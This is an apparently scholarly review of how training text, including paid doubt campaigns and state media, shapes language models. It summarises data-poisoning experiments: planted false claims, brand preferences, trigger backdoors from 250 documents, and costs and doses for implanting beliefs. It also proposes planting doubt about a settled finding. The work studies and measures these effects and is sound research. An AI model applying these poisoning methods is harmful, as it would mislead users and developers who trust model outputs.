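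### Why a text predictor matches its corpus

A base model does not weigh studies as the simulated policy makers do. It learns to predict the next token, and developers usually measure its errors by cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a context that occurs many times in the corpus and has two possible continuations, "proven" in a share $p$ of cases and "disputed" in the rest. If the model gives "proven" a probability of $q$, its average loss in that context is

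$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is negative when $q$ is below $p$, zero when they are equal and positive when $q$ is above $p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability equals the corpus frequency. The same holds for any number of continuations, because the loss is then a fixed amount that depends only on the corpus, plus a mismatch term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

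The loss depends on how well the model's probabilities match the training text, not on whether smoking causes cancer. If 85% of cases continue with "proven", a model that gives that word a probability of 85% has a loss of 0.42. A model that gives it 99%, which better reflects the evidence, has a loss of 0.70, and further training would lower its confidence.

This means that a model can be perfectly calibrated to its corpus but badly calibrated to the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines calibration relative to the corpus, by comparing a model's probabilities with how often each piece of information occurs in natural text. By that standard, 85% is exactly right as a forecast of what the next document will contain, but it is about 15 points too low as a degree of confidence in a settled finding.

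There is good evidence that base models come close to this kind of calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why with an example. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and good training should already have made such an easy improvement. They proved that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They then tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters by drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the smallest.

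But they tested trivia and mathematics, where most web text matches the answer key. A model that matches its corpus on such questions also matches the facts, so the results cannot show what happens on questions where paid text has made the corpus differ from the facts.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from anything else. A calibrated model must make up such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. The theorem assumes that the training data contains no falsehoods, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for such errors about facts that appear more than once. The link between smoking and cancer appears many times, so the theorem does not show that calibrated models must make false statements about it, although the paper's title may suggest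 that they must.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat errors in the training data as a separate cause of false answers, which they call "garbage in, garbage out" and consider too obvious to need a formal treatment. For manufactured doubt, the question is how much bad data goes in and in what form, which the paper does not address.

### How crawling and filtering change the share

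If a model simply matched its corpus, counting documents would predict its confidence. In a hypothetical corpus where 1,000 web pages discuss a settled finding, with 850 affirming it and 150 doubting it, the predicted level of doubt is 15%.

| What happens to the pages | Affirming | Doubting | Share that doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 850 | 150 | 15.0% |
| 40% of affirming pages bar crawlers | 510 | 150 | 22.7% |
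| A filter removes 60% of doubting and 10% of affirming pages | 765 | 60 | 7.3% |
| Both | 459 | 60 | 11.6% |

The share depends on the starting share $d$ and on the ratio $R$ of the two survival rates, doubting pages to affirming pages:

$$d' = \frac{dR}{dR + (1-d)}$$

With the crawler bans alone, $R$ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With the filter alone, it is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Removing half of all pages at random would leave $R$ at 1 and the share at 15%. Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which is a reason to expect $R$ above 1 for some subjects, but filters could easily push it below 1.

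The count is also crude, because the loss is averaged over tokens rather than documents. If each doubting page made its claim twice and each affirming page once, the original 150 doubting pages would supply 300 of 1,150 statements, or 26%. Many affirming pages also assume the finding without stating it. A hospital's advice on quitting smoking, for example, may never say that smoking causes cancer, so a count of explicit statements would miss it.

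### Why the simple prediction can fail

The derivation determines a model's answer only for contexts that recur in the corpus often enough to have a frequency. Most questions that people type are new, at least in their exact wording, so the model has to generalise from similar text, and its answer depends heavily on what counts as similar.

A model can generalise from style, among other things. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small language model on 10,000 artificial documents by three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both. The corpus as a whole contradicted itself and the documents carried no labels, but the model learned to distinguish the types of author. A simple test of its internal state halfway through a document could identify the type 98% of the time. When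 Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output was consistent with that type's beliefs.

In the invented example, this could hide most of the doubt. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 pages are written like think-tank reports and 130 of those express doubt, while only 20 of the other 800 do. A model that matched frequencies within each style would express doubt 65% of the time after a think-tank opening and 2.5% of the time elsewhere. The overall share is still 15%, but no single prompt would produce that rate. A plain question about smoking does not resemble the start of a think-tank report, so the model would probably express doubt in close to 2.5% of its answers to it.

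The artificial authors in Andreas's work were much easier to tell apart than real ones. A ghostwritten review has the style of an honest review and academics' names on it, so a model has few cues to distinguish the two. This reasoning predicts that disguised text does more damage per document than text with an obvious sponsor.

Style can also affect how much a model learns from a document. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained an existing model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, and each set appeared in five biographies written in its own style. If only the number of documents mattered, the model would favor each set half the time. Instead, it gave the newspaper-style version the higher probability in 60.7% of comparisons with the social media version and 63.9% of comparisons with the novel version. Scientific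 reports did about as well as newspapers. The model also favored correctly spelled versions over poorly spelled ones in 59.5% of comparisons.

On this evidence, a professionally edited opinion column would count for more than a forum post with the opposite claim. But Li and colleagues also removed, and could even reverse, the advantage of newspaper style by adding other biographies that agreed with the novel-style versions. They conclude that models give more weight to the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of the data. A think tank that contradicts most other sources on many subjects might therefore lose influence, while one that is reliable on everything except its funder's product would keep it. The effects of style and agreement were both found using invented biographies, and their size in real campaigns is unknown.

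Related facts in the corpus could also raise a model's confidence above the 85% that a count of explicit statements predicts. Accounts of the chemicals in tobacco smoke, lung cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers, and the warnings on cigarette packets all fit with the statement that smoking causes cancer and fit badly with its denial. These facts may offer less protection against a campaign that tells one coherent story. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) found that small models trained on mathematics had some preference for correct answers over random errors, but generally none for correct answers over a single consistent false rule.

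Post-training then changes what the base model learned. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It also tends to make models more confident in general. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to answer even when they are unsure.

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training makes models overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that models were overconfident after instruction tuning, or training on example answers, whichever examples the developers used. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the version tuned on example answers was fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in the version that was then trained on pairs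 of answers, with one marked as better.

Extra confidence helps only if the base model already favors the true answer. As a rough illustration, suppose post-training squares the probabilities of the true and false answers, then rescales them to add up to 1. A base model that gives a true finding 85% would then give it 97%, and most of the planted doubt would no longer be visible. On an obscure question where paid text has lowered the true answer to 40%, the same change would reduce it to 31%.

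### Rival predictions

Theory alone leaves three possibilities open. The most direct way to tell them apart is to train the same base model twice, with and without the paid text, and compare the probabilities the two versions give to the settled answer. The table shows how the version trained on the paid text should differ from the other.

| Prediction | Plain question on the targeted subject | Prompt written like campaign text | Question that no industry has disputed |
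|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of confidence | Less confident | Less confident | No difference |
| Doubt tied to style | No difference | Less confident | No difference |
| No effect | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The first prediction follows from counting documents. It also implies that confidence should fall further as the dose of paid text increases, so a third version trained on twice as much of it should be less confident still. The second prediction follows from Andreas's argument that models infer what kind of author they are continuing. The third prediction would hold if filters removed nearly all of the paid text, or if the related facts outweighed it.

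Both versions will probably produce some doubt when prompted with the opening of a press release against climate policy, because many people write that way without being paid to. Only a difference between the versions would support the second prediction. Testing a single finished chatbot doesn't allow this comparison, and post-training could hide an effect that was present in the base model.

For smoking and lung cancer, the second prediction seems the most likely, because the accurate text is abundant, comes in every style and fits with much of the rest of the corpus. The first is more plausible for narrow subjects, such as a single chemical that few people outside the industry have written about, where one ghostwritten review could make up much of the available text. Those subjects are also the hardest to test. For many such chemicals, including atrazine, no expert body has reached a firm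 conclusion that would show whether a model's uncertainty is a mistake.

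## What happens when models are trained on false or conflicting text

The best evidence on whether text changes a base model, the fourth link in the causal chain, comes from experiments that train models with and without chosen text. A few of these experiments also test the fifth link, whether the change outlasts post-training. Most of the experiments plant false facts or slanted preferences, while doubt campaigns mainly spread uncertainty, which could affect a model differently.

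### Random errors and a single false rule

To test whether consistent errors affect a model differently from random ones, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics. Each corpus had 5,000 problems, and each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors in the first corpus were random, while in the second a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

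The usual way to score such models is to check whether they give the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. But there were 12 possible random errors per problem on average. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution 50% and each error only about 4%. The correct solution would win every comparison even though the model had no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible errors together:

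$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}$$

A model that matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. A score above 50% shows a preference for the correct answer.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against a single false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
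| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors. No model preferred correct solutions to those of the single false rule. The scores far below 50% do not mean that the smallest models favoured errors, because small models give some probability to solutions that never occur in their training data. Even on a related corpus with no false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1%. The scores just below 50% in the last column arose mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text gets a higher probability. In later runs with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the scores were 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a single rule.

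An earlier version of the paper attributed the difference to compression. It argued that correct mathematics follows compact rules, while a model has to memorise each random error separately, so training favours the truth because it takes less capacity to store. The main evidence was that the correct solution won 79% of pairwise comparisons with two false rules, up from 47% with one. But the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%, so the extra wins came from splitting the errors' probability between two forms. The share also failed to rise in a second test, which used false rules that needed more and more stored constants. Krestnikov has withdrawn the explanation, although it remains in the paper's title.

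In one exception to the main result, a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the other steps correct. The model favored the correct solution in this case, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, but it shows that models can favor the correct solution even when the false one follows a single rule.

Frequency had a large effect on the single rule. When its solutions made up 60% of the corpus, the model preferred them in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it preferred them in 90%. If being in the majority helps a true rule as much, models should strongly favor accurate text about smoking, since it greatly outnumbers denials. Frequency had less effect on random errors. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the model still preferred the correct solution in 36.1% of comparisons, well above the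 20% expected if its preferences matched the frequencies in the corpus.

Unlike public science, these corpora gave the models no related facts to set against a false rule, no authors or styles to tell apart, and mostly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Contrarian claims are also less consistent than a single rule of arithmetic. Coan and colleagues' list includes both the claim that the planet is not warming and the claim that it is warming naturally. The tobacco industry's call for more proof was more consistent.

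Krestnikov's test closest to ordinary text used Wikipedia paragraphs with names swapped consistently, so that France always became Japan, for example. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 45.9–48.7% of pairs. This suggests that the result isn't limited to mathematics, but real campaigns to manufacture doubt don't swap names consistently across a whole encyclopaedia.

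### Replacing facts that a model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) began with models that had already learned the right answers. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. A chosen share of the texts gave a plausible wrong answer, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. The texts imitated encyclopaedias, news, academic writing, forums and social media.

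| False texts in the new training data | Planted answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25–35% of answers were typically ambiguous at every dose. Churina and colleagues conclude that false text replaces a fact instead of lowering the model's confidence in it. Individual answers also tended to flip suddenly after a long stretch of training with no visible change.

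The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The "ambiguous" category included any response that matched neither answer, even if it was just badly formatted. A model that gave the right answer with 99% confidence and one that gave it with 55% would both count as correct, so confidence could have fallen sharply without affecting the results. Every training text also stated one answer without hedging, and a model is unlikely to produce hedges that its training text doesn't contain.

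The figures fit the idea that models match their corpus fairly well. If 30% of answers were ambiguous, the planted answer made up about 10% of the rest at the 10% dose and 43% at the 50% dose. When Churina and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, the models trained on false English text gave fewer correct answers and more ambiguous ones, so false text in one language can lead to something like uncertainty in another.

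These conditions were harsh because the new training data contained only texts about the chosen facts, whereas a campaign's text would be mixed with billions of unrelated pages. With longer training, the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into repetition.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply training can implant a false claim in a model. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all described a world in which the claim was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80.

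The planted claims affected much more than the models' answers to direct questions. A model trained on the false claim that bakers use 450°F for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F, would use 450°F in code for a smart oven. The models also kept asserting most planted claims when the researchers told them that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. In debates with a second model, the trained models often defended the false claim.

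Training was much less effective at instilling claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Training worked better on false claims to which the model had already assigned a higher probability. Training a model to deny that smoking causes lung cancer should therefore be hard, while training it to accept a false claim about a little-known chemical should be easier.

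The planted claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A think tank with a large archive could produce that much text, but only a small part of it would concern any one claim. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model that had already been through post-training. Real campaign text comes earlier, and later training may weaken its effect.

In Slocum's experiments, it made no difference whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models favoured newspaper-style biographies over novel-style ones. One possible reason is that Li's documents contradicted one another, so the models had to choose between sources, while Slocum's all agreed. A real corpus is more like Li's in that respect.

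Making the documents agree more closely with the false story and state it more directly did help. This evidence suggests that an article that only hints at a problem with the science would plant a false belief less effectively than a flat denial.

### Small doses during pretraining

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments get into a corpus, also tested how such comments affect a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens came from planted comments favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the same brand than to those statements with the names swapped. Models trained without the comments favoured that brand in 52–55% of cases.

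The table gives the increase over those models at the 0.1% dose, before and after a standard round of post-training.

| Parameters | Base model | After post-training | Part of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

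The effect on base models was about the same at every size, but the larger models kept less of it after post-training. Each of the three pairs of brands had only 20 test prompts, so the last two figures in the third column could easily be noise.

The effect grew much more slowly than the dose. In the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, 0.001% of tokens produced an increase of 11.2 points, and a hundred times as much text produced only 19.0. But even the smallest dose was heavily repetitive. Its roughly 520,000 tokens came from 40 texts of about 50 tokens each, so each text appeared about 260 times. A spammer could post comments on that scale, but a think tank would rarely publish the same paragraph so often.

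The highest dose is also large for one subject. Graf and colleagues devoted 0.1% of the corpus to comparing two companies, while all the sites in CARDS together could have supplied at most about 0.15% of C4, spread over dozens of claims.

Most of the planted text looked like a chat or a list of questions and answers. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels marking who was speaking, the base model changed almost as much, but after post-training the effect in the largest model was −0.3 points. Ordinary articles are more like the unlabelled version, which is a reason to doubt that a small amount of campaign text would still have a visible effect in a finished assistant.

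In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. Some of the planted text favoured one product over another, and some made false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. Both kinds of bias remained after two stages of post-training. The 7-billion-parameter model also gave false areas for the two states.

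All the planted text in that study was written as chats, which may have helped it last. The two teams also used different post-training data, so their results do not show whether model size, text format or post-training determines what remains. Neither study tested a settled scientific question, where post-training examples might restate the right answer directly.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

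Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents could change a model's behaviour regardless of how much other text it trained on, while 100 were not enough. They tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

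Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then an unusual string of characters called a trigger, then random tokens. The trained models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, so the result does not show that 250 articles could change what a model says about smoking.

The arithmetic of prediction explains why the amount of other text hardly mattered. If 250 planted documents continue a phrase one way and $N$ other documents continue it another way, the planted share is

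$$\frac{250}{250 + N}$$

For a trigger that appears nowhere else, $N$ is zero, so the planted share is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. Ordinary text does dilute a planted claim about smoking and cancer, because many other documents discuss the subject. With 10,000 of these documents, the planted share is 2.4%. In a corpus twenty times larger, with 200,000 of them, it falls to 0.12%.

Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to target. Their own experiment on preferences measured doses as shares of the corpus, so it does not show that 250 comments could change a preference.

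A rare subject falls between these cases. If 250 company-funded documents discussed an industrial chemical and only 50 others did, the company-funded ones would make up 83% of the documents about it, and the chemical's name would work somewhat like a trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but it fits the prediction that obscure subjects are the most vulnerable.

### False answers, decisions and stories

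Training a model on a false statement may change what it says without changing its behavior. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matched control models on the same number of true statements. Each model then played a guessing game that was not in its training data.

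In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program's rule never changes, so any change in its choices must come from the model's answers.

With 1,000 false statements per country, the models favoured the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct questions. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. The game's ability to correct one wrong answer explains only part of the gap. When a single question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, far less often than on direct questions.

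Despite the gap, training on false text lowered the program's accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points, often because a mixture of true and false answers led it to give a third city instead.

At half the dose, the smallest model still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases, so a test of its answers would have marked those cases correct. But its average margin for the true capital in those cases had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. If only the two capitals are compared, a margin of 0.15 gives the true one a probability of about 54%, down from almost 100%. This is the clearest case in these experiments of false text destroying a model's confidence while leaving its answer correct. The model was very small and the false text consisted of flat falsehoods, but the result shows that checking answers alone can miss most of the damage.

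Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one set of models by training them on true statements. Where false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired models favoured the right capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Control models that received the same extra training reached 88.4% in the game.

The repaired models had not gone back to the false capitals, since the program picked one on only 25 of the 825 boards where direct questions favoured either the truth or the falsehood. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative because they favoured "true" about half the time, whether or not that was right. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in a web corpus, accuracy after the repair was 82.7%. The severe failure therefore applies to an extreme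 case, since real campaigns cannot remove all the accurate text.

#### The Australian bushfires

The second half of the study used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, only 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

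Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on a mix of text in which 100 passages from the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. One control used corrected posts and another used neutral text. They trained each version three times and gave each resulting model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, for a total of 36 answers per version.

| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson |
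|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. Requests for a public briefing drew false answers most often, in 7 of 9 cases. The three training runs gave 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12, while no run of the neutral or corrected control models gave more than one.

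Only seven of the 15 answers that contained the false story repeated its figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of the 15 answers.

Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the passages in four ways to separate the effect of the number from that of the story, pairing either 24 (the correct number) or 183 (the inflated one) with either "charges" or "arrests for arson". When trained on passages about arrests, the model asserted arrests in 58.3% of answers if the passages gave the correct number and 66.7% if they gave the inflated one. When trained on passages about charges, it never asserted arrests, even if the number was inflated. Each version produced only 12 answers, but the difference was in the same direction in all three training runs.

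This is closer to how doubt campaigns work than naming a false capital is. A passage with the right number and a misleading description would pass a check of its figures, much as the tobacco committee's pamphlets would pass a check of their individual studies. But the posts made a definite claim instead of encouraging readers to withhold judgement.

The false story also continued to affect the models' decisions after they had mostly stopped repeating the number "183". The researchers asked how many people were charged over deliberately lit fires and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. As training went on, the models' use of "183" fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3, while wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. The model trained on neutral text also made 68 wrong decisions, because it often guessed 133, so the posts account for only part of the error. With corrected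 text, 48 decisions were wrong.

Tian and Rizoiu describe a similar test of medical misinformation in a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Clinicians judged the harm in generated passages without knowing which model had written them. Expert review of whole passages can catch a misleading account that a list of factual questions would miss, and it would also suit tests for false balance.

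### Planting doubt instead of falsehood

All these experiments planted false facts or slanted preferences. The sentence "Smoking does not cause lung cancer" directly contradicts the true one. "Scientists have not yet proved that smoking causes lung cancer" is also false, but it is about the evidence and leaves open whether smoking is dangerous. "More research is needed" may not be false.

This difference affects how researchers measure the result. Graf, Zhang, Churina and their colleagues all compared the probability of a planted statement with that of its alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can answer a question about smoking in three ways.

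| Answer | Before training on doubt | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 96% | 72% |
| "No" | 2% | 1.5% |
| "It is unclear" | 2% | 26.5% |

Comparing only "yes" with "no" gives 98% for "yes" in both columns, which would suggest no effect even though more than a quarter of the answers now express doubt. Slocum and colleagues skipped responses that did not clearly favour either side, so their scores could miss the same change. Churina and colleagues counted ambiguous answers but grouped them with every other kind of unusable output.

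*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that someone who controls a neural network can set its parameters to lower its confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its answers correct. This shows that the effect is possible in principle, but the method changes the network deliberately, so the proof does not show that ordinary training on doubtful text would have the same effect.

Hedging words in a question can also change a model's answers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) added 50 expressions such as "I think it's" and "I'm sure it's" to prompts and found that accuracy varied by more than 80% between them. In a widely used pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, while expressions of certainty tended to accompany questions. A model might therefore learn that "I think" signals an answer,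 with little effect on its confidence in that answer. "Scientists disagree" could have a very different effect, so an experiment should test the two phrases separately.

The missing experiment would train models on text that casts doubt on invented facts. The facts should be invented because nobody can tell exactly how often a model has already seen a real one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) avoids this problem by using made-up diseases and cures. It trains models on many paraphrases of each fact, then asks about the fact in forms that did not appear in training. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) offers a way to build the comparison group. Its training data includes 1,000 people with conflicting biographies and 1,000 without, and a second version of the data leaves out one biography from each conflicting pair.

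Suppose that 1,000 documents say that an invented dust called dorvane causes lung scarring. Researchers could train one model on these alone and others on the same documents plus one of the following:

| Added text | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "The survey recorded dorvane levels and lung scarring in forty towns." |
| Denial | "Dorvane does not cause lung scarring." |
| Hedged agreement | "Dorvane probably causes lung scarring." |
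| Scientific dispute | "Scientists disagree about whether dorvane causes lung scarring." |
| Call for research | "More studies are needed before anyone can link dorvane to lung scarring." |

The neutral text controls for the effect of extra training, which can change a model regardless of the text's content. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original on general exam questions. A model trained on true capitals lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two could be chance. Neutral text also controls for repetition. A document that disputes a link has to name it, and repeating "dorvane" next to "lung scarring" could conceivably strengthen the association the document is meant to weaken.

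The researchers would add 10, 50, 150 or 1,000 documents of each kind. If the model matched frequencies, 150 documents describing a dispute would give that view a 13% share. The researchers would then measure the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "it is unclear", the percentage the model states and the hedging in its longer answers. They would repeat the measurements after post-training to test whether any effect remains in the finished assistant.

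The effect would probably be larger for an invented dust than for smoking, because packet warnings, hospital records and decades of other evidence show that smoking is harmful. A second round should use a real settled finding. Slocum and colleagues' method could do this with few resources, because "scientists still disagree about whether smoking causes lung cancer" is itself a false claim that researchers can plant. They would write several thousand documents describing that disagreement, train a model on them, and ask it how likely it is that smoking causes lung cancer.

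## What state media shows about influence through training data

In the training experiments, researchers planted the text themselves, so the results don't show whether any institution's own publications have changed a widely used model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the fullest attempt to find out, though they studied governments rather than companies. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models*, reports six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries. They accept that no single study is decisive but argue that influence from state media best explains the results of all six.

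### Chinese state text in training corpora

The team started with two collections of text that the Chinese state writes or selects. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. The team compared them with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. CulturaX has been filtered and deduplicated, unlike the raw archive that the DFRLab's audit searched.

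To compare two documents, the team counted the five-word sequences in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times that sequence $i$ occurs in each document. Two documents with 500 different sequences each, 100 of them shared, would score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

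About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among documents that mention football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most of the matching documents share only some passages with the state's articles, and only 12% come from a known government or Chinese news website. Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because official phrases spread across the Chinese web. The 24% is therefore the share of documents that contain state wording. The state probably wrote a much smaller share. The study supports the first three links in the causal chain for this corpus, since the wording was published, crawled and kept.

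*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's own summary in Good Authority, reports 41 times as much state news as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts wording from state news on any site, but counts only Wikipedia pages hosted by Wikipedia. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording on any site too, the ratio was about 12.

Commercial developers might have filtered this text out, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised it. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and counted the phrase as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters in the model's ending had to be changed to match the original. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high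 as for the other phrases.

The state phrases were no easier to guess than the other phrases. In a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases' openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% for the others. This is good evidence that the commercial models trained on state wording (the third link), but they could have learned that wording from the many other pages that repeat it. The models also reproduced a few three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts, and these passages are more likely to come from the articles themselves.

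### Training a model on scripted news

Only the third study changed a model's training data, so it provides the only experimental evidence of the six on the fourth link, whether the text changes the model. The team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched by topic, year and length
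- Chinese web pages without state wording, matched by length

Each version then received the same short post-training, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version with no added Chinese text.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave a more favourable answer than the original model to almost 80% of the questions in Chinese. This figure does not measure how much more favourable the answers were. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, so learning more Chinese cannot explain the whole effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country".

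The first 6,400 articles came to at most 3.3 million tokens, about as much text as Slocum and colleagues needed to plant a false claim. But all the new training text was scripted, whereas about three quarters of the CulturaX documents on even the most affected subject had no matching state wording. One of the journal's referees objected that commercial models learn from a mixture that includes neutral and critical text. The team replied that the state's share is large on sensitive subjects and that the experiment is only suggestive. The objection does not undermine the comparison between the three kinds of text, but it is a good reason not to expect an effect this large in a commercial model. Another reason is that the scripted news came late in the model's training, and recent text tends to have more influence.

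A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The effect was smaller when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial assistants are post-trained on far more than the 6,706 examples used here, so less of the effect might last in them.

### Answers in Chinese and English

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, so the fourth study compared the models' answers in different languages. If a model relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should affect those answers most. The Llama experiment supports this, because scripted news changed answers in Chinese much more than those in English.

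In November 2023 the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each was written in, then asked the assistants to pick the more favourable one. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give. With a language model as the judge, the share for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

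The fifth study replaced the team's questions with real ones about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

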